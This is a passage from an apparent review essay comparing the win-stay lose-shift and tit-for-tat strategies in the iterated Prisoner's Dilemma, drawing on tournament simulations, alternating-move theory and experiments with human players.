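Most of the other trained programs remember more than one round. The overall winner used a table of responses to the opponent's first two moves and both players' last two. Harper and colleagues found that strategies that took account of the opening rounds generally beat similar ones that did not. The opening moves give a clue about what kind of opponent a program faces, but win-stay lose-shift responds only to the previous round. *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms*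 (Knight, Harper and colleagues, 2017) similarly reports that players with long memories did better than many others when 164 strategies competed in pairs in evolving populations.

### Thousands of random fields

Even a field of 176 is one particular selection, and the trained programs had practiced against most of it. To vary the selection, Glynatsi and Knight (2020), in *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance*, ran about 45,700 tournaments with programs drawn at random from a pool of 195. For each of 11,420 trials they drew:

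- a field size between 3 and 195, and that many programs
- a match length between 1 and 200 rounds
- a probability of a mistaken move between 0 and 1
- a probability between 0 and 1 that the match would end after each round
- a number of repetitions between 10 and 100.

The same programs then played four types of tournament: a standard one with a fixed length and no noise, one with noise, one with an uncertain end, and one with both. No program played against a copy of itself. Each program took part in about 5,150 tournaments of each type.

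Fifth place is a better result among 150 programs than among six, so Glynatsi and Knight converted places to a scale from 0 for first to 1 for last. They divided the number of programs that finished above a given program by *N* − 1, where *N* is the number of programs in the tournament. A program's median on this scale across tournaments summarizes its record.

Tit-for-tat's median normalized rank in standard tournaments was 0.34, equivalent to 35th place in a field of 101. Its rank in the 2017 tournament was similar, at 58th out of 176, or 0.33. Win-stay lose-shift placed 62nd in that tournament, or 0.35. If the two strategies were as close in the random fields, win-stay lose-shift's median would have been about 0.36, although the shorter matches could have changed that.

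Neither rule is among the top fifteen in any of the four types of tournament, or in all four combined. The fifteenth program in the standard tournaments had a median of 0.075, so win-stay lose-shift was typically well below the leaders. Ten of those fifteen were the programs trained for the 2017 study. They had done well in the field they were trained for, and also did well in random selections from a similar pool.

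Some of the other results depend on how Glynatsi and Knight drew the chances of a mistake and of a match ending. If the chance of a mistake is above one half, a program mostly does the opposite of what its author intended. If a match has an even chance of ending after each round, it lasts two rounds on average, and programs that always defect do best. Only a quarter of such matches reach a third round, which is the first in which win-stay lose-shift and tit-for-tat can differ, because they make the same move until the round after their first defection.

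The published version, *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024), therefore concentrates on tournaments in which the noise and ending probabilities were both at most 0.1. That leaves about 1,150 tournaments with noise, about as many with an uncertain end, and 117 with both. The top-fifteen lists for these tournaments don't include win-stay lose-shift or tit-for-tat either.

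### Cooperating as much as the others do

Glynatsi and colleagues also examined what behavior goes with a good rank. They measured how often each program cooperated after each of the four outcomes of a round in each tournament, and correlated these frequencies with the program's rank. A positive number in the table below means that programs that cooperated more in that situation tended to finish lower.

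| Cooperating after | No noise | Noise up to 10% | Win-stay lose-shift | Tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual cooperation | −0.50 | −0.21 | always | always |
| Being defected on | 0.23 | 0.34 | never | never |
| Defecting on a cooperator | 0.13 | 0.23 | never | always |
| Mutual defection | 0.41 | 0.55 | always | never |

The rules differ only in the last two rows. Each rule cooperates in one situation where cooperation went with a lower place, but the correlation for win-stay lose-shift's habit is about three times as strong without noise and more than twice as strong with noise. These are correlations over a very mixed collection of programs, so they don't prove that changing one habit would change a program's place. The comparison between grim and win-stay lose-shift in the 2017 tournament is better evidence, since those two rules differ in just one habit, and its result agrees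 with the correlations.

Cooperating after mutual defection was associated with a lower rank in tournaments without noise, and even more strongly in tournaments with noise. The result with noise is more surprising, because the usual argument for win-stay lose-shift is that it copes with mistakes.

The paper's main finding is that, in most types of tournament, the typical winner cooperated about as often as the average program in its field. Glynatsi and colleagues suggest that this may explain tit-for-tat's early success. Tit-for-tat copies its opponent's last move, so without noise the two players' totals of cooperative moves in a match differ by at most one. Tit-for-tat therefore cooperates a lot in a cooperative field and little in a hostile one.

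Win-stay lose-shift does not adjust in this way. Suppose an opponent cooperates with a fixed probability, regardless of earlier moves. By the formulas for long matches, win-stay lose-shift cooperates with it in exactly half of the rounds, whether that probability is 5% or 95%. It cooperates throughout only if the opponent never defects. It is therefore too generous to a player that nearly always defects, but it gains points against one that nearly always cooperates, because it defects much more often than that player does.

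That last case shows the limits of the advice to match the average. A program can score more by cooperating less than a generous opponent, and tit-for-tat finishes only a third of the way down the rankings although it matches every opponent's cooperation. The best programs cooperate with strong opponents and exploit weak ones, and matching the average seems to be a by-product of this. Knight and colleagues similarly found in their study of extortion that exploiting weak opponents need not prevent cooperation between strong ones.

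### Noise and grudges

Harper and colleagues repeated their tournament with a 5% chance that any move would be reversed, or about ten mistakes per player in a 200-round match. The best average score fell from 2.955 to 2.573. The winner was DBS, a program that analyzes its opponent's behavior and allows for accidental defections. Two programs trained with noise came next. Neither tit-for-tat nor win-stay lose-shift reached the top fifteen.

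With noise, win-stay lose-shift ought to outscore tit-for-tat, and it does when each plays copies of itself. But noise also changes how opponents behave. Many programs in the library respond to a defection by defecting for the rest of the match. They cooperate with every nice opponent throughout a match without noise, but with 5% noise, one player or the other makes a mistake within about ten rounds on average, which triggers this permanent defection.

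With noise, grim won an average of 155.6 of its 175 matches, almost as many as the program that always defects, which won 157.3. Without noise, grim wasn't among the fifteen programs with the most wins. Noise therefore turns a field of nice but unforgiving programs into a field of defectors a few rounds into each match, and win-stay lose-shift does worst against defectors.

The next table gives the long-run points per round that the two rules earn when both players make the wrong move 5% of the time:

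| Opponent | Win-stay lose-shift earns | Tit-for-tat earns |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3.83 | 3.04 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 2.78 | 2.25 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 2.78 | 2.86 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Always defect, or an unforgiving program after the first mistake | 0.68 | 1.10 |

Win-stay lose-shift scores 0.79 points a round more than tit-for-tat against an unconditional cooperator and about 0.42 fewer against a defector. In a field of only these two kinds of opponent, it would fall behind tit-for-tat once there were about twice as many defectors as cooperators. In the 1993 simulations, where mistakes were much rarer, win-stay lose-shift took over a population and then earned close to 3 points a round because it mostly played copies of itself. In a round robin, it plays a copy of itself in one match at most.

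Jianzhong Wu and Robert Axelrod had similarly judged much earlier that win-stay lose-shift was not robust. In *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1995), they added noise to the field of Axelrod's second tournament and compared win-stay lose-shift with two other remedies for mistakes, generous tit-for-tat and contrite tit-for-tat (which accepts one round of punishment after defecting by mistake). Generous tit-for-tat was highly effective when the other players had not adapted to noise. When they had adapted, contrite tit-for-tat was even better, because it restored cooperation quickly without letting opponents exploit it.

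When one of two contrite tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, it gets 5 points and its partner gets 0. In the next round the partner defects and the first player cooperates, which reverses the payoffs, and then both cooperate again. Each ends up 1 point short of what cooperation would have earned, so the pair loses 2 points, compared with 3 for two generous players and 5 for two win-stay lose-shift players. At the conventional payoffs, contrite tit-for-tat therefore loses less when recovering from mistakes in carrying out moves than win-stay lose-shift, which is known for recovering from mistakes.

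Without noise, contrite tit-for-tat makes no accidental defections to make up for, so it plays exactly like tit-for-tat. The two finished 58th and 59th in the 2017 tournament.

### Classifying the opponent first

Adaptive Pavlov, a relative of win-stay lose-shift written by Jiawei Li, won a 2005 contest in a series held in 2004 and 2005 for the twentieth anniversary of Axelrod's tournaments. The contest allowed only one entry per person. In 2004, as Glynatsi and Knight recount, a team from Southampton University had entered 60 programs that could recognize each other, and some of them gave up points so that a few could finish at the top.

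Li's program plays tit-for-tat for the first six rounds and uses the opponent's six moves to classify it:

| Opponent's first six moves | Classified as | Response |
|---|---|---|
| C C C C C C | Cooperative | Continues with tit-for-tat |
| D D D D D D | Always defects | Always defects |
| D C D C D C | Tit-for-tat that opened with a defection | Cooperates twice in a row, which ends the alternation |
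| D D C D D C | Win-stay lose-shift that opened with a defection | Defects once more, then cooperates |
| Anything else | Random | Always defects |

The program repeats the classification every six rounds. Against an unconditional defector it scores the same as tit-for-tat. Against a random player it soon defects all the time and averages close to 3 points a round, while both tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift average 2.25.

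Against win-stay lose-shift, Adaptive Pavlov defects in round 7, when win-stay lose-shift also defects. An ordinary tit-for-tat player would cooperate in that round, and the three-round cycle would continue. After the mutual defection, win-stay lose-shift cooperates, Adaptive Pavlov does too, and the two cooperate from then on.

Despite its name, the program behaves more like tit-for-tat with an added step for identifying the opponent than like win-stay lose-shift. Its victory is evidence that identifying the opponent helps, but it is little evidence for repeating a move that scored well. Most of its extra points over simple win-stay lose-shift come from opponents that always defect or move at random, which confirms that the simple rule does poorly against them.

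In *Engineering Design of Strategies for Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Competitions* (2011), Li, Hingston and Kendall later proposed judging strategies over many different fields of competitors, because the outcome of a single competition depends on who takes part. Adaptive Pavlov's results in Knight's lists support this. In the list of 176, it ranks 61st, one place above win-stay lose-shift and three below tit-for-tat. In the list of 260, it ranks 95th, 40 places above win-stay lose-shift but 28 below tit-for-tat. A revised version from 2011 ranks slightly higher, at 54th and 93rd.

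*Memory-n strategies of direct reciprocity* (2017), by Christian Hilbe, Luis Martinez-Vaquero, Krishnendu Chatterjee and Martin Nowak, studies a family of "all-or-none" strategies, which cooperate only if the two players made the same move in each of the last few rounds. Win-stay lose-shift is the version that looks back one round. The version that looks back two rounds is 34th in the list of 260, about a hundred places above win-stay lose-shift and well above tit-for-tat.

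A variant of win-stay lose-shift defects twice after an unconditional defector exploits it, then cooperates again. It cooperates every third round instead of every second, and earns 0.67 points a round instead of 0.5. The defector's average falls from 3 points to 2.33, which is less than it would earn by cooperating. Against a random player, the variant cooperates a quarter of the time and earns 2.63 points a round instead of 2.25. However, it recovers from mistakes more slowly. Two players who both use it need three rounds to return to cooperation and lose 9 points between them, compared with two rounds and 5 points for win-stay lose-shift.

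## Wedekind and Milinski's experiments with human players

A tournament program follows the same rule for the whole match, but a person can notice that a partner always defects and stop cooperating. In the mid-1990s the biologists Claus Wedekind and Manfred Milinski tested whether people play anything like win-stay lose-shift and whether those who do score well. They also tested the theoretical prediction that the rule does well when both players move at the same time, and that generous tit-for-tat does better when they take turns.

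### Why taking turns matters

In the alternating game, players take turns deciding whether to incur a cost *c* to give the other a benefit *b*. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* (2022) gives two examples of exchanges that rarely happen simultaneously: people doing each other favors and vampire bats sharing blood.

In *The alternating prisoner's dilemma*, Sigmund and Nowak (1994) found that evolution often ends with win-stay lose-shift when players move simultaneously, as it had in their 1993 simulations. When players take turns, generous tit-for-tat tends to win among strategies with a short memory.

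The reason is how each pair recovers from a mistake. In the next table, player A makes the odd-numbered moves and player B the even-numbered ones, and A defects by mistake at move 3.

| Both players use | 1 (A) | 2 (B) | 3 (A) | 4 (B) | 5 (A) | 6 (B) | 7 (A) | 8 (B) | 9 (A) | 10 (B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win-stay lose-shift | C | C | D* | D | C | D | D | C | D | D |
| Tit-for-tat | C | C | D* | D | D | D | D | D | D | D |
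| Generous tit-for-tat (a typical case) | C | C | D* | D | D | C | C | C | C | C |

With win-stay lose-shift, B retaliates at move 4. Both sides have now defected, so A returns to cooperation at move 5. If the players moved simultaneously, B would return to cooperation at the same time and the retaliation would end. But B moves after A, so B has just defected and received help. That counts as a win, and B defects again at move 6. A has now cooperated and been met with defection, so A defects too. The pattern of two defections and one cooperation repeats until a player makes another mistake.

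Two tit-for-tat players do even worse at first, because each defection leads to another without end. Generous players retaliate against a defection only two times in three, so one mistake leads to two retaliations on average.

Later mistakes can also restart cooperation, so what matters in a long match is the average. These are the long-run scores per round that each strategy gets with its own kind when mistakes are very rare, where a round in the alternating game means one move by each player:

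| Strategy | Simultaneous moves | Alternating moves |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | (*b* − *c*)/2 | (*b* − *c*)/2 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | *b* − *c* | (*b* − *c*)/2 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | *b* − *c* | *b* − *c* |

When players take turns, win-stay lose-shift earns no more when playing itself than tit-for-tat does, and it can no longer resist defectors. A player who always defects receives help every second time and so averages *b*/2, where *b* is the benefit of being helped. This is always more than the (*b* − *c*)/2 that win-stay lose-shift players average with each other, where *c* is the cost of helping. In the simultaneous game, a population using the rule can resist defectors if *b* is more than 2*c*.

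Win-stay lose-shift can still exploit unconditional cooperators when players take turns, because it repeats a defection that succeeded. Taking turns therefore removes only one of Nowak and Sigmund's two explanations for the rule's success.

In *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013), Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues studied a larger set of simple strategies in a noisy alternating game. Evolution led to always defect, grim, or a mixture of cooperative strategies, the most common of which they call Forgiver. Forgiver answers a defection with one defection and then returns to cooperation, even if the other player defects again. In the report's notation it is (1, 0, 1, 1), which differs from win-stay lose-shift only in what it does after defecting on a cooperator. With Forgiver, B would have cooperated at move 6 in the table and the quarrel would have ended.

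### Fifty-eight students in Bern

Wedekind and Milinski (1996), in *Human cooperation in the simultaneous and the alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, had people play both versions of the game. According to *In the real world, where the players sometimes make mistakes*, part of biologist Jaroslav Flegr's textbook *Frozen Evolution*, the players were 58 first-year biology students at the University of Bern who played for money and did not know the theory.

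The students mostly cooperated in both versions of the game. Wedekind and Milinski classed 70% of them as "Pavlovian" and 30% as similar to generous tit-for-tat. The two groups differed in what they did after defecting against a partner who had cooperated. The Pavlovian players almost always defected again, as win-stay lose-shift does, while the others almost always went back to cooperating, as tit-for-tat and generous tit-for-tat do. Few students fell in between, so the researchers did not need an arbitrary cutoff to separate the groups.

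If the percentages apply to all 58 students, about 41 were Pavlovian and 17 were not, and the 95% confidence interval for the Pavlovian share is roughly 58% to 81%. The Pavlovian majority is therefore unlikely to be due to chance in which students signed up, though first-year biology students at one university may not play like other people.

As the theory predicted, Pavlovian players seemed to do better when moves were simultaneous, and the generous group earned more when moves alternated. But the students kept the same strategy in both versions of the game instead of switching to the one that suited each.

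Because the researchers did not assign the strategies, the experiment is a weaker test of them than it first appears. The Pavlovian students may have differed from the generous ones in other ways that affected their earnings, such as how closely they watched their partners. But a difference of that kind ought to help the same people in both versions of the game, and the ranking of the two groups reversed. That reversal is the best evidence in the experiment that the strategies themselves made a difference.

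The cooperation in the alternating game is harder to explain with the pure rule. After a single mistake, two players who followed it exactly would fall into a cycle in which they cooperated in only a third of their moves. Since most students were Pavlovian and cooperation still dominated, either they seldom defected or they had some way out of the cycle that the pure rule lacks.

Some later work has found people less consistent. In *The effect of sequentiality on cooperation in repeated games*, Ghidoni and Suetens (2020) compared simultaneous with sequential moves and found large differences in behavior. Players are less uncertain about what the other will do when they move in sequence. A person's strategy in one version may therefore be a poor guide to how they would play in the other.

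### More careful than the rule

Wedekind and Milinski also found that the Pavlovian players were "smarter than predicted". They lost less to defectors than pure win-stay lose-shift would have, and they exploited cooperators more readily.

The second difference suggests that some players defected without provocation. Win-stay lose-shift never defects first on purpose, so without a mistake it would cooperate with an unconditional cooperator for the whole match. A player who exploits cooperators more readily than that has to try defecting to see how the other player responds.

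The first difference bears directly on the rule's main weakness. A player who loses less to a constant defector has to cooperate less often after mutual defection than the pure rule does. One way is the repair from *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma on a Cycle*, which is to cooperate only some of the time. The next table shows what this gains and what it costs at the conventional payoffs:

| Cooperates after mutual defection | Earns against always defect | Always defect earns | Average rounds for two such players to get from mutual defection to mutual cooperation |
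|---|---|---|---|
| Always (the pure rule) | 0.5 | 3 | 1 |
| Three times in four | 0.57 | 2.71 | 2.4 |
| Half the time | 0.67 | 2.33 | 6 |
| One time in four | 0.8 | 1.8 | 22 |
| Never (grim) | 1 | 1 | never |

Cooperating only half the time after mutual defection is a poor way to make win-stay lose-shift less exploitable. It reduces the loss to a defector only from half a point per round to a third of a point, and the player takes six times as long to restore cooperation with a partner like itself, because both have to cooperate in the same round.

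A player who remembers more rounds loses fewer points. A constant defector and a well-meaning partner who has made one mistake look the same for two rounds. In both cases, the player cooperates while the other defects, and then both defect. The third round back distinguishes them, because both players cooperated before a single mistake, whereas a constant defector had defected in that round too.

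A player could follow win-stay lose-shift but stop cooperating once it saw that longer pattern. Against an opponent that always defects, it would cooperate only in rounds 1 and 3. Over 30 rounds it would earn 28 points, compared with 29 for tit-for-tat and 15 for pure win-stay lose-shift. After an ordinary mistake, two such players would still return to cooperation as quickly as two players using the pure rule.

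Wedekind and Milinski's Pavlovian students seem to have used a modified form of win-stay lose-shift. According to Flegr, they used information from several previous rounds, which made them more successful than either of the two textbook strategies. How much this reduces the weakness against defectors depends on how quickly a player gives up trying to cooperate, but a fairly short memory removes nearly all of it. The students' good results therefore support a rule that starts as win-stay lose-shift but stops returning to cooperation after mutual defection when doing so fails. They don't show that the pure rule does well against defectors.

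### What a few dozen moves can show

"Pavlovian" is a loose label. The test that separated the two groups covers one of the four situations a player can be in, and very different strategies pass it:

| Strategy | Cooperates after defecting on a cooperator | Cooperates after mutual defection | Group by the first test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-stay lose-shift | never | always | Pavlovian |
| Strategy trained for the 2017 tournament | never | 12% of the time | Pavlovian |
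| Grim | never | never | Pavlovian |
| Always defect | never | never | Pavlovian |
| Tit-for-tat | always | never | Generous |
| Generous tit-for-tat | always | one time in three | Generous |
| Always cooperate | always | always | Generous |

Flegr adds that in the other three situations, too, both groups almost always behaved as their strategies prescribe. That would exclude grim and always defect for most of the Pavlovian students. But it is hard to reconcile with the finding that these students lost less to defectors, since a player who always cooperates after mutual defection loses exactly as much as one following the pure rule. Both can be true if the students cooperated again after an occasional mutual defection with a cooperative partner but stopped cooperating with a constant defector. Cooperation rates for the four situations, averaged over all partners, would hide this difference.

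The small number of moves is a second problem. Most rounds of a cooperative match end in mutual cooperation, after which nearly every strategy cooperates again, so only the few remaining rounds help to distinguish strategies. If a student cooperates after three of five mutual defections, the true probability of cooperating after mutual defection could be anywhere from about 15% to 95% (again a 95% confidence interval). That range includes both generous tit-for-tat and the strategy that won the 1993 run described by Brembs, which cooperates after 94.6% of mutual defections. Even a student who defected all five times after exploiting a cooperator might cooperate up to half the time in that situation in a longer match.

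A few dozen moves per player are therefore enough to show that people fall into two broad groups, but not to identify the rule each person follows. This may partly explain why later estimates put the share of people who use win-stay lose-shift much lower. With so few decisive rounds, luck can also substantially affect a single player's earnings.

### A game of Memory between rounds

If the Pavlovian students were keeping track of several rounds, a distraction should make their strategy harder to play. Milinski and Wedekind (1998) tested this in *Working memory constrains human cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. One group of students played the game without interruption. The other played a move of the card game Memory after every round. Each student turned over two of 32 cards, removed them if they matched, and otherwise turned them back and tried to remember where they were.

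Without the card game Memory, most students again played Pavlovian strategies and the rest played like generous tit-for-tat. The share of generous players rose when students also had to play Memory. Some students kept playing Pavlovian strategies despite the interruptions. They did worse at Memory than the others but better in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Milinski and Wedekind concluded that the two tasks use the same limited memory.

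Pure win-stay lose-shift hardly seems demanding enough to explain the effect of distraction, since a player has to remember only one move more than for tit-for-tat. Stevens, Volstorf and colleagues (2011), in *Forgetting constrains the emergence of cooperative decision strategies*, interpret the result differently. They suggest that the undisturbed students used the last two rounds, while the distracted ones fell back on a simpler strategy that uses one. On this reading, the extra memory is needed mainly for the additions that protect a win-stay lose-shift player from defectors. People would then be most likely to lose that protection when distracted.

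Part of the shift may also have come from distracted students who lost track of the last round and cooperated, as most people did most of the time. If this often happened after they had defected on a cooperator, they would look generous without having adopted a generous strategy. The design also compares one task with two, so it cannot separate the effect of memory load from the effect of being interrupted after every round.

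Stevens and colleagues tested how well people remember a partner's last move. They showed 216 participants in Berlin the faces and names of simulated partners, each of whom cooperated or defected at random, and paid them five cents each time they correctly recalled a partner's last move. Participants were wrong in 9.5% of cases with five partners, 22.5% with ten and 24% with fifteen, while guessing would give an error rate of 50%. They still made mistakes when they met the same partner twice in a row, though in fewer than one case in ten.

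Forgetting has the same effect as noise on win-stay lose-shift, because a player who misremembers the partner's move always does the opposite of what the rule prescribes. If both players misremember one time in ten, two win-stay lose-shift players still average more than two tit-for-tat players, at 2.60 points a round against 2.25 with the conventional payoffs.

Stevens and colleagues' own simulations were less favorable to win-stay lose-shift. They let nine well-known strategies compete in a population of 99 until only one was left, and repeated this 1,000 times for each rate of forgetting. With little forgetting, grim won most often and win-stay lose-shift won only a small percentage of runs. As forgetting increased, always defect and grim displaced the cooperative strategies. Their simulations stopped as soon as one strategy had taken over, whereas Nowak and Sigmund's ran for millions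 of generations, which gave win-stay lose-shift time to replace the strategies that spread first.

Later work on distraction has mostly measured how much people cooperate, which reveals little about their strategies, and the results conflict. Mieth, Bell and Buchner (2016), in *Cognitive Load Does Not Affect the Behavioral and Cognitive Foundations*, found no effect of a second task in a game where one player moved after the other. Mieth, Buchner and Bell (2021), in *Cognitive load decreases cooperation and moral punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma game*, used simultaneous moves and had some players classify tones throughout. Those players cooperated less and punished their partners less.

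Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments*, varied how many previous rounds players could remember and found that cooperation was highest with two. Stevens and colleagues attribute the same memory length to the undisturbed students of 1998. A player needs to remember one more round to tell a constant defector from a partner who has made a single mistake.

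## What people do in repeated games, and whether it suits the rule

Robert Young suggested that win-stay lose-shift does well because of the opponents it meets. It outscores them if their q2 and q3 add up to more than 1, meaning that they readily cooperate both after being exploited and after exploiting. Wedekind and Milinski's students made too few moves to show whether people play this way. Economists have since run the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with many more people, who play dozens of matches against changing partners and earn money for their points.

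### Finding out a person's strategy

Researchers can learn which strategy people use by asking them or by inferring it from their moves (Romero and Rosokha, 2023). Dal Bó and Fréchette did both with the same players in *Strategy Choice in The Infinitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*. The payoffs were T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12, with R either 32 or 48. After 20 minutes of ordinary matches, each player wrote a plan by choosing an opening move and a reply to each of the four outcomes of a round. For another 20 minutes, players still chose every move themselves, but they could see what the plan would have done and revise it between matches. The plan then determined their moves for about 15 matches, so a careless plan cost them money.

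To infer strategies from moves, a researcher lists candidate strategies and assumes that each player follows one of them, apart from random slips. Suppose players stick to their strategy in 96% of their moves, the rate Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated for their longest matches. If tit-for-tat correctly predicts nine of a player's ten moves and grim predicts seven, the player's record is (0.96/0.04)² = 576 times as likely under tit-for-tat. A computer then searches for the share of players using each strategy that makes all the players' records together as likely as possible.

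Players' written plans and the estimates from their moves agree well about how many people defect. In matches averaging ten rounds, leaving out players with unusual plans, the share playing always defect was 18% in the plans and 23% in the estimates, and the share playing tit-for-tat was 50% in both. The two methods agree less about which cooperative strategy people use. In one set of shorter matches, 36% of players had written down tit-for-tat, but the estimate from their moves was 13%, with most of the difference going to grim. Tit-for-tat and grim differ only when the other player returns to cooperation after a defection, which seldom happens in a match of four rounds. This confusion matters little when comparing win-stay lose-shift with tit-for-tat, because without mistakes both rules cooperate throughout with tit-for-tat and grim players.

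### Few people choose the rule

These are the shares of players whose final plan was one of the four best-known strategies:

| Average match | R | Players | Always defect | Tit-for-tat | Grim | Win-stay lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 rounds | 32 | 50 | 70% | 6% | 6% | 0% |
| 2 rounds | 48 | 56 | 36% | 13% | 36% | 2% |
| 4 rounds | 32 | 44 | 50% | 11% | 5% | 0% |
| 4 rounds | 48 | 46 | 11% | 33% | 39% | 2% |
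| 10 rounds | 32 | 50 | 22% | 42% | 12% | 2% |

(Always defect includes plans that would cooperate only in situations they never reach. Of the 50 players with other plans, 22 opened with a defection and then played tit-for-tat.)

Three of 246 people chose win-stay lose-shift as their plan. Dal Bó and Fréchette also gave another 126 people a menu of ready-made strategies that included it. One person picked it from the menu, another built it by hand, and two picked a version that opens by defecting.

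The payoffs explain only part of this. With R at 32, always defecting is the best reply to win-stay lose-shift, because T + P = 75 is more than 2R = 64. With R at 48, cooperating is the best reply even in the shortest matches, so people in a group that all used the rule would have had no reason to stop. Only 2 of the 102 people who wrote plans at that payoff chose the rule.

Mistakes are supposed to be what makes the rule worth using, and Dal Bó and Fréchette's players made none that the experimenters imposed. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, added them. Their 384 participants at Harvard played the benefit-and-cost game in matches of eight rounds on average, and in most sessions the computer reversed each move with probability 1/8. Players learned what the partner had actually done but not what the partner had meant to do. The researchers set the benefit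 in some sessions at four times the cost precisely because two players of win-stay lose-shift then have no reason to abandon it, even with that many mistakes. They estimated the following shares from the last four matches of each session:

| Benefit ÷ cost | Chance of a mistake | Always defect | Tit-for-tat | Grim | Lenient strategies | Win-stay lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1/8 | 29% | 19% | 14% | 18% | 0% |
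| 2 | 1/8 | 17% | 6% | 7% | 62% | 0% |
| 2.5 | 1/8 | 14% | 9% | 11% | 60% | 0% |
| 4 | 1/8 | 23% | 7% | 4% | 63% | 0% |
| 4 | 1/16 | 5% | 4% | 3% | 82% | 2% |
| 4 | 0 | 7% | 14% | 15% | 40% | 0% |

A lenient strategy lets at least one defection pass before it retaliates. The most common lenient strategies were tit-for-two-tats and a version of grim that defects permanently only after three consecutive rounds that each include a defection. The 2% estimate for win-stay lose-shift is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The estimates of zero are uncertain too, because Fudenberg and colleagues tested their method on simulated players and found that it can miss strategies with a share below 5%.

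An atlas of replications lists one repeat of the experiment, by Camerer and colleagues in 2016, which FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* entry records as successful. Success meant a significant effect in the same direction as the original, so the result gives little evidence about the individual strategy shares.

Theory was better at predicting in which sessions people would cooperate than how they would do it. Rossetti and Hilbe (2023), in *Direct reciprocity among humans*, draw the same conclusion from their review of experiments in which players did not know when the game would end.

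The estimates are far from the 70% of "Pavlovian" players in the 1996 experiment. Fudenberg and colleagues point out that those students rarely cooperated after mutual defection, so they think the students' play looks more like some kind of grim. That interpretation contradicts Flegr's account but would explain why the students lost so little to constant defectors.

People also departed from win-stay lose-shift after mutual defection in an experiment that should have suited the rule. In *Greater effects of mutual cooperation and defection on subsequent cooperation*, Horita (2020) had 40 Japanese students play 42 rounds with a fixed partner and showed them a false report of the partner's move about a quarter of the time. A model that used both players' last moves predicted their choices best, as one would expect if they played something like win-stay lose-shift. But mutual defection made them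 less likely to cooperate in the next round, whereas win-stay lose-shift always cooperates then.

Even people who cooperate after mutual defection may not be following the rule. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, told participants that they were playing a computer program that would never cooperate again after a single defection. After defecting, 52% of these participants went back to cooperating at least once, and 24% did so in three or more matches, although this could only lose them points. Some of the behavior that looks like win-stay lose-shift in other experiments is probably the same kind of error.

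### The four probabilities, measured

Dal Bó and Fréchette's plans make it possible to calculate the average player's four numbers directly, by adding up the shares of players who chose to cooperate after each outcome:

| Average match | R | q1 (both cooperated) | q2 (cooperated alone) | q3 (defected alone) | q4 (both defected) | q2 + q3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 rounds | 32 | 0.34 | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.26 |
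| 2 rounds | 48 | 0.63 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 4 rounds | 32 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 0.43 |
| 4 rounds | 48 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| 10 rounds | 32 | 0.84 | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.72 |

The average sum is below 1 in every row. It rises with the length of the match, and in the four-round matches it also rises with the reward for cooperating. Few individual players were suitable opponents for the rule, with between 0 and 11% having a sum above 1. In the ten-round matches, 60% of players had a sum of exactly 1, most of them tit-for-tat players, and 34% had a sum below 1.

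The reason is that hardly anybody planned to cooperate with a partner who had just defected on them (q2), and win-stay lose-shift earns 5 points for only one round before such an opponent retaliates.

Breitmoser (2015), in *Cooperation, but No Reciprocity*, analyzed moves instead of plans and describes the typical player differently. He found that "semi-grim" strategies summarize play well in four experiments. A semi-grim player cooperates after mutual cooperation, defects after mutual defection, and otherwise chooses at random. In the working-paper version, Breitmoser (2012) makes the probability of cooperating the same after either of the two unequal outcomes (q2 = q3), so q2 + q3 exceeds 1 only if that probability is above one half.

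In the plans, by contrast, q3 is several times as large as q2. Part of the gap between the plans and the observed moves may arise because people who have just defected alone are more often habitual defectors than the average player is. Observed moves will therefore show less cooperation after that outcome than the average plan would. But Breitmoser reports that the pattern also holds for individuals, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

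Breitmoser and Teresa Backhaus later extended the analysis to twelve experiments. Their *Individual Strategy Choice in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2024) sorts people into defectors, cautious cooperators and strong cooperators. Both kinds of cooperator are semi-grim and differ only in how often they cooperate in the first round. An earlier version, *Inequity Aversion and Limited Foresight in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2021), reports that each type plays much the same way across experiments, while the numbers of each type depend heavily on the payoffs and other conditions. On this account, better payoffs increase the number of cooperators without making any of them more forgiving.

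Mistakes do seem to make people more forgiving. When a partner defected for the first time in Fudenberg and colleagues' noisy sessions, the other player kept cooperating in 63 to 77% of cases if the benefit was at least twice the cost. Their estimated strategy shares imply similar rates of leniency, and also show how many people would return to cooperation after a single defection of their own. Adding the share of lenient players to the share who would return gives a rough q2 + q3 for the round after the first defection in a match:

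| Benefit ÷ cost | Chance of a mistake | q2 + q3 after a first defection |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1/8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1/8 | 1.4 |
| 2.5 | 1/8 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 1/8 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.2 |

So Young's guess is right about people who play for high stakes and know that accidents happen. But these sums describe only the first defection, and most of these players lose patience after the second or third.

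Experience mainly changes how often people reach each situation. Between the first and second 20 minutes of Dal Bó and Fréchette's sessions, first-round cooperation rose from 68 to 83% in the four-round matches with the high reward and from 42 to 62% in the ten-round matches. In the two-round matches with the low reward, it fell from 12 to 9%. Experience therefore pushes groups toward either steady cooperation, where win-stay lose-shift and tit-for-tat earn the same, or steady defection, where tit-for-tat earns more.

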